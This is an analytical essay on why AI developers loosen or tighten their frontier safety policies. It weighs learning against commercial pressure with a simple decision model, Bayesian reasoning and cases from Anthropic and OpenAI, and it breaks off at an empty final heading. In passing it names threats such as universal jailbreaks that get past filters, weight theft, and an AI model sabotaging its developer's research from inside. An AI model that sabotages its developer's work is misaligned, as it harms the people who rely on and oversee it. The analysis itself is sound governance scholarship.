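# Telling Learning from Commercial Pressure When AI Companies Revise Their Safety Policies

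## What the safety policies are and how companies revise them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the developer will test its models for severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what safeguards it will require if the tests find danger. The companies wrote these policies largely voluntarily, and they revise them often. They usually explain a revision by saying they have learned something about the risks or about how the policy works in practice, while critics usually attribute it to commercial pressure. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the events that precede a revision tend to bring new information about risk and raise the commercial cost of caution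 at the same time.

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published one by December 2025. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

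### What a framework contains

The policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards or a halt. In the 2025 text of Anthropic's policy, for example, a model crosses one threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needs a set of protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

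Most frameworks also provide for stopping if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. It found that all twelve provide for updating the policy.

Together, these pieces give the commitments an "if-then" form. If a model crosses a given threshold, the developer must have the matching safeguards in place before going further, and must stop if it cannot. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

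The higher level became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI was developing a model named Astra. The framework sets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity at a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule this out. It imposed stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered enough further evidence to place the model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*). The company's own staff therefore judge from incomplete tests whether the "if" in these commitments has been met, and in this case they acted before they were certain.

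A company can revise any part of a rule of this kind, and Anthropic has revised each. In October 2024 it changed the testing schedule, from a full assessment every three months to one every six. In May 2025 it narrowed a safeguard, so that ASL-3 security no longer has to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it reworded the threshold for AI that automates AI research.

The remaining part is the consequence, which is what the company must do when the safeguards are missing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which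 Anthropic aspires to follow but does not commit to following alone. The policy still promises delay in some situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A change like this has a broader effect than a change to any single threshold, because it can alter what the company must do when it crosses the thresholds even if the thresholds themselves stay the same.

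### Who can change a framework, and what a change leaves in public

The companies revise their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out this process and commits the company to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside firm is to review whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. OpenAI divides the work under its framework among an internal Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and a board committee. An outside commentary on Google DeepMind's latest text, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the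 revision an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

The law limits this freedom less than one might expect. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. But OpenAI designates a separate document for that purpose, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, which only partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents where legal requirements go beyond its policy or differ from it.

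An outsider studying a revision has up to four things to work with: the new text, a redline (a copy with every insertion and deletion marked), a changelog, and a stated reason. Anthropic provides the most. Its page of current and past versions (Anthropic, 2026) links redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed far more, so a reader has to compare those texts by hand or rely on the company's summary. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its models, also lists recent changes to the policy. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) described version 3.1 of its own policy by adding a passage to the blog post that had introduced version 3.0 seven months earlier.

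A company's stated reasons for revising its policy need careful reading, because the company writes them and its motives are in dispute. These reasons also sound much alike. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 by saying it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and the 2025 text similarly refers to the lessons of the previous year. But OpenAI (2023) described the first version of its framework as a distillation of its "latest learnings", when it had no earlier policy to learn from. This language is standard in such announcements, so it is weak evidence that learning caused the change. A specific reason is stronger evidence, because an outsider can at least ask whether it is true and whether it would justify that particular edit.

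### The versions so far

The table gives the dates Anthropic's policy versions took effect and the dates Google DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs. The dates come from the changelog in Anthropic's policy, the version list on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, and OpenAI's documents, the later of which is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Company | Version |
|---|---|---|
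| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Beta |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1 |
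| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | 3.4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are each planning a further document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced on 18 August 2026 that the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current Preparedness Framework. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safeguards published on 18 November, explains existing practice, so the April 2025 text is the latest on record. Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of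 AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Learning, commercial pressure and confounding

A revision is a loosening if the new text requires less of the developer than the old, and a tightening if it requires more. Many revisions do both. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval but also added a new threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also mixed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented it as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and that experts split over the change. The direction of a revision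 is therefore best judged clause by clause, and even then people can disagree. Anthropic presented its July 2026 rewording of the threshold for automated research as a more exact statement of what it had meant, but someone who had read the old wording more broadly could fairly call it a loosening.

Companies and critics disagree about why safety policies are loosened or tightened. Learning here means that a company revised its policy because of new evidence about the risks, the safeguards or how well the policy works. Commercial pressure means that it did so because of a change in how much complying would hurt its revenue, market position, funding or contracts. These effects can be large. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of models uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it said that its new security measures had caused great cost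 and delays to its research.

Both learning and commercial pressure can lead a company to either loosen or tighten its safety policy. A company can loosen a rule because it has learned that a danger is smaller than it feared, or tighten one because a large customer insists on better security. Commercial pressure also doesn't imply that anyone is lying, since people under a deadline can sincerely come to believe that a rule that is holding them up was always too strict.

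Suppose a restaurant kitchen has a hygiene rule that a cook stops work every hour to check the temperature of the cold store. For a year no guest falls ill. Then, in the middle of the busiest week of the season, the owner changes the check to once every three hours. The owner says a year without illness has shown that the hourly check was excessive. One of the cooks thinks the owner did it because the dining room was full and every check delayed orders.

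Both of them are right that the year was clean and the week was busy. The busy week also supports both explanations, because each crowded evening makes the check more of a nuisance and, if no guest falls sick, adds to the evidence that the kitchen is safe. This is called confounding, which means that two possible causes are hard to separate because one event affects both. (The next section formally describes the extreme case, observational equivalence, in which the two explanations predict exactly the same observations.) The clean year is also weaker evidence than the owner claims. The cooks were checking every hour, so the year doesn't show what would have happened if they had checked less often. Both causes may also have contributed. Perhaps the owner had suspected since spring that the rule was too strict, but only changed it once it began to cost money.

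For AI companies, the equivalent of the restaurant's busy week is a triggering event, which precedes a revision and which somebody offers as its explanation. It may be a much stronger model, a rival's launch or a legal deadline. An outsider then needs evidence that favours learning over commercial pressure as the explanation, or the reverse. In the restaurant, it would help to know whether the owner had ever relaxed a rule in a quiet week in February, when there was nothing to gain by it, or added checks on a full Saturday night because of a bad reading. A note from January promising a longer interval after twelve clean months would help much more, because the owner would have written it before knowing how busy the twelfth month would be.

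## Why both explanations predict the same revision

The events that precede a revision of a safety framework affect it by two routes, which a diagram with four boxes can show. Arrows run from the event to the company's information about risk and to its commercial stakes, and from each of these to the revision. According to *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), the geneticist Sewall Wright invented diagrams of this sort and first used them to work out how far genes and development each determine the fur colour of guinea pigs.

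If the learning explanation is right, the arrow from stakes to revision is missing: the company's costs may have changed, but that made no difference to the policy. If commercial pressure is the right explanation, the arrow from information to revision is missing. An outsider usually sees only the event and the revision. The boxes in between contain test results, staff opinions, sales forecasts and contract talks, and most of these stay inside the company. Both explanations therefore lead from the same visible event to the same visible revision. (A fuller diagram would have a fifth arrow, from stakes to information, because commercial pressure can distort the evidence itself. The problem arises even without it.)

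### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a company is weighing up one requirement, such as a month of extra testing before each release. It keeps the requirement as long as

p × h × L ≥ c

Here p is the company's estimate of the chance of the harm, h is the share of the harm that the requirement prevents, L is the loss if the harm happens, as the company weighs it, and c is the cost of complying. The left side is what the requirement is worth to the company. L and c can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. A company that drops a safeguard because it isn't worth the trouble is making this kind of comparison, though without putting numbers into a formula.

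Let p be 2%, h 0.5, L 1,000 and c 8. The requirement is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, more than its cost of 8, so the company keeps it.

Now suppose new tests convince the staff that the harm is less likely than they thought, and p falls to 1.4%. Learning has reduced the requirement's worth to 7, and it still costs 8, so the company drops it. Or suppose the tests show nothing new, but a rival is about to release a similar model, and this commercial pressure raises the cost of a month's delay to 12. The requirement is still worth 10, so the company drops it. In both cases an outsider sees that the framework used to require a month of testing and no longer does.

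With h and L fixed, the requirement is worth 500 × p, so the company keeps it if 500p is greater than the cost c and drops it if 500p is less. An outsider can tell from the published text which of the two is greater, but not the values of p and c, or whether p, c or both changed. For example, the company would delete the requirement with a belief of 1.4% and a cost of 8, a belief of 2% and a cost of 12, or a belief of 0.5% and a cost of 3.

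The model also applies to tightening. A company that has declined a requirement worth 7 and costing 8 will adopt it if p rises to 2% or if the cost falls to 6.

The values of the other two symbols can also change. If the month of testing catches fewer problems than the staff had hoped, h might fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the requirement is again worth 7. This is also learning, but about the safeguard rather than the danger. If new leaders care less about the harm, L might fall to 700, with the same result, but this is neither learning nor commercial pressure. A revised cost estimate can be hard to classify too. After running a rule for a year, a company may find that it always cost 12, not the 8 it had budgeted. The market has not changed, so the company has learned something about how the policy works, but its reason for revising the rule is still money.

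### Observational equivalence

Economists have long faced the same problem when studying prices. The price and quantity of a good depend on both supply and demand, and either may have shifted between observations. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with first recognising the difficulty, in 1915. Data on pig iron seemed to show that buyers wanted more of it as its price rose. Wright pointed out that demand had been shifting, so the data instead showed how much producers would supply at each price.

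Lewbel's survey defines two possible values of an unknown quantity as observationally equivalent if the same observable facts could hold under either. The quantity is identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. When a company revises its framework, the unknown is the cause of the revision, and the observable facts are the event and the change in the text. If an outsider knows nothing about the company's beliefs and costs, "learning" and "commercial pressure" are observationally equivalent, because each can produce any revision the other can.

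More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two explanations. The economist Charles Manski illustrates this problem in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) with an observer who sees a person and their reflection move together. The observer wonders whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Answering this requires some knowledge of optics, because watching for longer cannot settle it. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks twelve times between them, and a thirteenth revision would add little if it followed another event that changed both the evidence and the costs.

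Comparing companies does not easily separate the two explanations either. In April 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind published revisions about two weeks apart. One company may have reacted to the other, or both may have reacted to the same circumstances. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) calls this the reflection problem. He shows that a researcher cannot tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members without already knowing who belongs to the group, and may not be able to tell even then.

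An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing which companies face more commercial pressure. The two groups would then know the same things about risk on average, so any difference in how they revised their policies would be due to the pressure. But in practice the pressure comes from events such as rival launches and legal deadlines, which are not randomly assigned.

The study of how people choose is a closer parallel, because a choice also depends on both a belief and a motive. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people care about fairness.

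Manski imagined six types of proposer. Three want only to maximise their own payoff, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers differ in how likely they think a given offer is to be accepted. Manski worked out the best offer for each type, and four of the six offer exactly half. Two of these four are purely selfish and offer half only because they expect the other player to turn down a smaller offer. An even split therefore doesn't show whether the proposer is fair or selfish.

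The other two types can be identified from their offers. A selfish proposer who thinks that even low offers have a good chance of being accepted offers a quarter, and a fair-minded one who thinks that even an equal split may well be rejected offers two thirds. So some choices are more informative than others, even when the observer cannot see the beliefs behind them.

Manski's remedy is to measure beliefs separately by asking people to state probabilities, as economists have increasingly done in surveys since the early 1990s. The equivalent for a safety framework would be for the company to publish its risk estimate before deciding whether to change the rule. This remedy is weaker for companies, because a company with a launch coming up may have a great deal to gain from skewing its estimate, while survey respondents usually have little.

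### When the risk grows and the rule still goes

With the original numbers as the starting point, an event could raise p from 2% to 2.4%, making the requirement worth 12, and also raise the cost of complying from 8 to 15. The company would then drop the requirement even though, by its own estimate, the danger has grown. The higher cost must explain the decision, because what the company learned about the risk was a reason to keep the requirement.

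An outsider who knew what the requirement was worth to the company could even work out the least its cost must have risen, without the company ever publishing a figure. The company kept the requirement when it was worth 10, so the cost was then at most 10. It dropped the requirement when it was worth 12, so the cost is now more than 12 and has risen by more than 2. Manski calls this partial identification, which means narrowing a quantity to a range when its exact value can't be found.

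The reverse case is just as informative. If the cost of complying visibly falls from 8 to 7.5 and the company drops the rule anyway, the rule must now be worth less than 7.5 to it. Either the company has learned something about the risk or the safeguard, or it has come to care less about the harm.

These cases are informative because information and stakes favour opposite decisions, so the outcome shows which was stronger. When evidence of lower risk coincides with higher costs, both favour loosening, so the outcome doesn't show which was stronger.

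The outsider must also be able to see the information, and the company's estimate of the risk matters, not the outsider's own. Manski gives an example from research on why young people stay in school. If an economist assumes that students consider their own ability when they estimate how much schooling will raise their earnings, but the students don't, the economist may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings.

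A critic of an AI company can make the same mistake. The critic thinks a new model is more dangerous than the last one, sees the company loosen a rule, and concludes that it put money before safety. But the company's own tests may have led it to believe that p had fallen to 1.4%. Even if that estimate is badly wrong, misjudging a risk is a different fault from knowingly accepting it for revenue.

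### How one document supports opposite conclusions

Readers' reactions to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which in February 2026 ended the company's earlier promise to pause, are an example of this. Anthropic said three things together had made the old policy hard to sustain. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards the policy would require for more capable models.

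In the model's terms, the ambiguity of the tests concerns p, and the difficulty of acting alone mainly concerns c. The political climate affects both sides of the comparison. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, so their slowness was evidence about how well the policy worked. That slowness also left competitors free to carry on, making it more expensive for Anthropic to hold back. The company was blunter with the press. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, and Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

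In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects opposing reactions to the change. Ruben Bloom saw it as a bitter "I told you so" for those who had predicted that competition would wear down such promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, had never believed in the policy and asked others to note that the cynics had been right again. But Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, described the revision as an attempt to work out which commitments do the most good, after the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

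Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how both sides can read the same document and each think it supports their explanation. Under the rule, a reader multiplies the odds they gave an explanation before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

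Suppose a trusting reader starts out 80% sure that a company loosened a safety policy because it had learned something, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a distrustful reader starts at 20%, or 1 to 4. The company then publishes an announcement that lists lessons learned. Both readers think such an announcement would be 90% likely if the company had really learned something and 85% likely if it had given in to commercial pressure. The announcement therefore multiplies each reader's odds by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, which moves the trusting reader to 81% and the distrustful one to 21%. Both have reasoned correctly, and both would have expected the announcement. Almost all of their confidence comes from what they believed before they read it. Manski makes a similar point about social scientists, who often draw different but logically valid conclusions from the same data because they begin with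 different assumptions.

Now suppose the company loosens the rule just after publishing a higher estimate of the risk, and both readers consider this ten times as likely under commercial pressure as under learning. The trusting reader's probability that the company was learning drops from 80% to 29%, and the distrustful reader's drops from 20% to 2%. They still disagree, but both now think pressure is the more likely explanation.

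Yudkowsky and Bloom have a point, because Anthropic's promise did not last, as some people predicted, and those who relied on it were wrong. The revision is strong evidence about whether such promises hold, but much weaker evidence about why this one did not, because a company that had honestly found its promise unworkable would have dropped it too. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, treats these questions separately. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

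Readers can also interpret everything a company does to fit the explanation they already hold. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety, published nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including version 3.0 and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of things the company had done for safety at a cost to its business, such as supporting California's Senate Bill 53 and not selling to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes Amodei's remark that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. That is true, but a reader who always does so, or who accepts every loosening as a lesson learned, can't learn anything from the company's behaviour, because every act then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

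### What "the real reason" means when there are two

Both p and c can change before the same revision, which makes it less clear what "the real reason" means, though much of the argument about version 3.0 is over which explanation is true. The table shows four ways a company could come to drop the requirement that was originally worth 10 and cost 8. The last two columns show what the company would have done if only the evidence, or only the cost, had changed.

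| Situation | New worth | New cost | New evidence alone | New cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence changes | 7 | 8 | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Only the cost changes | 10 | 12 | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Both change, and either is enough | 7 | 12 | Drops it | Drops it |
| Both change, and both are needed | 9 | 9.5 | Keeps it | Keeps it |

If only one thing changed, that is the real reason, and without it the company would have kept the rule.

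When the new evidence or the commercial pressure alone would have been enough to make the company drop the rule, philosophers call the revision overdetermined. The usual test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. If either one had been absent, the other would still have led the company to drop the rule, so the test wrongly implies that neither was a cause. A company spokesperson could truthfully say that the evidence alone justified the change, and a critic could truthfully reply that the company would have made it for the money anyway.

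In the last row, the new evidence lowers the requirement's worth from 10 to 9, and the market raises its cost from 8 to 9.5. Neither change alone would have made the requirement cost more than it was worth. The restaurant owner, for example, had suspected since spring that the hourly check was too strict, but changed it only when it began to cost money. It makes no sense to ask which was the real reason, because the owner would have kept the rule if either the suspicion or the expense had been absent.

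It is often more useful to ask what would bring the rule back. If only the evidence changed, the company should restore the rule once the danger looks as large as it did before. If only the cost changed, the rule should return when the market calms down or p rises to at least 2.4%. If both changed and either was enough on its own, reversing one will not bring the rule back: with p back at 2% the rule is worth 10 but still costs 12, and with the cost back at 8 it is worth only 7. If both changes were needed, reversing either one is enough. The four cases look the same on the day the company deletes the rule, but they lead to different predictions about what it will do later.

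Anthropic's own explanation for version 3.0, a combination of unclear evidence, politics and requirements that one company can hardly meet alone, is closest to the last row. If that is accurate, either clear proof of danger or a law binding its competitors might be enough to move the company back towards its old promise. The executive's remark to TIME suggests instead that competition was reason enough, in which case proof of danger might not be enough while its competitors kept advancing.

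## Capability jumps: a stronger model is both more dangerous and more valuable

Safety frameworks tie their strictest rules to what a model can do, so those rules are most likely to take effect when a company develops a much stronger model. A stronger model also makes learning and commercial pressure especially hard to tell apart, because a single test result can show both that the model is dangerous and that it will sell.

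One example comes from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was out by late June 2026. (A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released.) Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might replace the rare experts who can develop new biological weapons. The same results could also give a seed company a reason to become a customer.

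Astra, the OpenAI model that reached the Critical threshold in 2026, was also both more dangerous and more valuable. The tests that worried OpenAI in August showed large gains in both coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI later found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding security flaws and turning them into working attacks, and that it used far fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Using fewer tokens makes both attacks and paying customers' ordinary work cheaper.

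A threshold puts little burden on a company until a model approaches it. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees, but it could hire these people gradually while its models were still too weak to need the standard. If a company finishes a model before the safeguards are ready, it has to delay the whole launch.

This can lead a company to make a promise and later break it without learning anything about the danger, a pattern economists call time inconsistency. Suppose that if a model triggers a requirement, meeting it will bring the company a benefit of 10 and a burden of 12, for a net loss of 2. If the company puts the chance of that in the coming year at 5%, the promise has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the company will make it if it earns goodwill worth 1. Once a model triggers the requirement, keeping the promise means a loss of 2, and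 the company will keep it only if breaking it would do at least as much harm through lost trust.

But an approaching threshold also makes people examine the rule more closely. Engineers have to work out which attackers a security standard covers and how much each protection helps, and they may find real mistakes in a rule that nobody has had to apply before. In the earlier model, a capability jump raises the chance of harm, p, and the cost of complying, c, and it also prompts the company to reconsider h, the share of the harm that the requirement prevents. The resulting revision can therefore make the requirement stricter or looser.

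### Anthropic narrows a security standard before a launch

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, and called this the "first real test" of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic released the model under its ASL-3 protections, eight days after changing what those protections had to achieve.

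The change concerned employees who might steal the model's weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. The new text excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. An employee counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still requires strong controls against employees without such access.

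Anthropic justified the change by describing how it expected harm to occur. The biological threshold concerns many people getting hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's filters on almost any question, than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. The other threshold requiring ASL-3 security covered models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The main danger there was that the model would sabotage Anthropic's work from the inside, which doesn't require theft. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its page of policy versions.

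Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the launch, arguing that a company should not quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute to meet it. Greenblatt also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights, and a large share of its technical staff might have access to one. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff may not be able to stop outsiders.

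Greenblatt disputed Anthropic's reasoning too, arguing that thieves might want a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that it could then spread widely. A stolen model that automates AI research could also speed up the work of less careful developers. Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger from Opus 4 was large, and credited Anthropic with explaining its changes better than its rivals did.

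The more serious concern was that Anthropic might have broken its own policy. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. If the standard was not ready, Anthropic had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to delete the weights, and it could not train equally capable models until the standard was in place. Greenblatt suspected that the security Anthropic had ready met the new wording but not the old, and asked why else it would have changed the text. If so, Anthropic might have been out of compliance before 14 May.

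Greenblatt also listed several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. It might also have decided only after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, although that would have left about a week before the launch. Version 2.2 does state that all of Anthropic's models at the time had to meet only the lower ASL-2 standard, but Anthropic may have carried that sentence over from the previous version.

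One reader replied that a late change is not always a bad sign. If the risks become clearer only as a model approaches the threshold, an unbiased company could reasonably conclude at the last minute that a lower bar is enough, though a company that understood the risks well in advance would have no such excuse. The reader conceded that biased judgement would produce the same pattern, and saw this as a reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies. Greenblatt answered that the point of publishing a policy is to let people comment before it matters, which they can't do if the company changes it just as it starts to apply.

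Opus 4, the stronger model, was better at helping novices with weapons, so learning about the danger was a reason to tighten the standard. Suppose p rose from 2% to 4%, with L still at 1,000 and the cost at 8. Protection against insiders would then be worth 0.04 × 1,000 × h, or 40h, and Anthropic should drop it only if h is below 0.2. The learning explanation therefore requires Anthropic to have concluded that stopping these insiders prevents very little of the harm. Anthropic did say this, and it gave reasons that an outsider can check.

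However, those reasons do not depend on anything that happened in May. Anthropic had revised its thresholds six weeks earlier, on 31 March, without changing the insider exclusion. The changelog describes no test, incident or study from those six weeks that changed the company's view. Perhaps its staff had not thought the point through until they had to build the protections. But the launch and the consequences of falling short were also closer by then.

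It would help to know whether Anthropic's security met the old wording on 13 May. If it did, and Anthropic could have kept meeting it, the company gained little from the change, and commercial pressure is a weak explanation. If it did not, the launch may have depended on the change. Even then, the company could sincerely have thought the old requirement was pointless, so learning and commercial pressure could both explain the change.

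### Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel weapons

A year later, Anthropic rewrote a capability threshold while a new model was approaching it. Version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the definition of a model that can help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The old definition is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new one.

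| Part of the definition | Before version 3.3 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people obtain and use such weapons | Replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing them |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
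| How much harm could follow | Far more than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19 or more |

Anthropic said it changed the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern." Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believed that its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would work equally well for the new one.

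Critics disagreed. In *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, the blogger Mowshowitz describes the new threshold as strictly harder to reach, and therefore as another weakening of the policy. Mowshowitz also objects that the threshold treats a lack of top experts as the only obstacle that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* likewise says the change raises the bar, and questions Anthropic's decision not to run new tests with human participants afterward.

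Calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross goes too far, because the revision lowered the level of harm required. A model that could replace a leading specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. But the critics are right about the first row of the table, because a model that greatly helps an expert team but can't replace an expert could now stay below the threshold.

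This mattered little for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considered less capable overall than an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already placed Mythos Preview below the threshold because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of version 3.3's threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success, and that it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

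That description comes close to the old wording, "significantly help threat actors," which used a team with expert backing as its example. It isn't certain that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because that also depends on whether the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. But the new wording made it easier for Anthropic to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

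Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card within four weeks of the revision, after extensive internal use of the model, so its staff may well have had early results when they rewrote the threshold. They could have learned from those results that the old wording was too vague, since a capable model gives almost any scientist significant help. They could also have seen that Mythos 5 was about to cross the old threshold.

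The commercial explanation is weaker here than for the insider change, because crossing the threshold would no longer have stopped the launch. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's plan for a model that crosses it has been to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic did much of this anyway, by adding filters that restrict advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of the model, and by giving only vetted users the unrestricted abilities.

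By not declaring the threshold crossed, Anthropic mainly avoided the awkwardness of releasing a model without the security it recommends for the whole industry. For models past this threshold, it recommends security that even a well-resourced attacker would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic admitted that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

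The filters also show that hurrying to launch can make a safeguard stricter. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized broad and robust coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly," and would make the filters more precise later. A crude filter takes less time to build than a precise one and blocks more harmless requests. After testing the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed the model below the threshold "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

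### OpenAI slows down Astra

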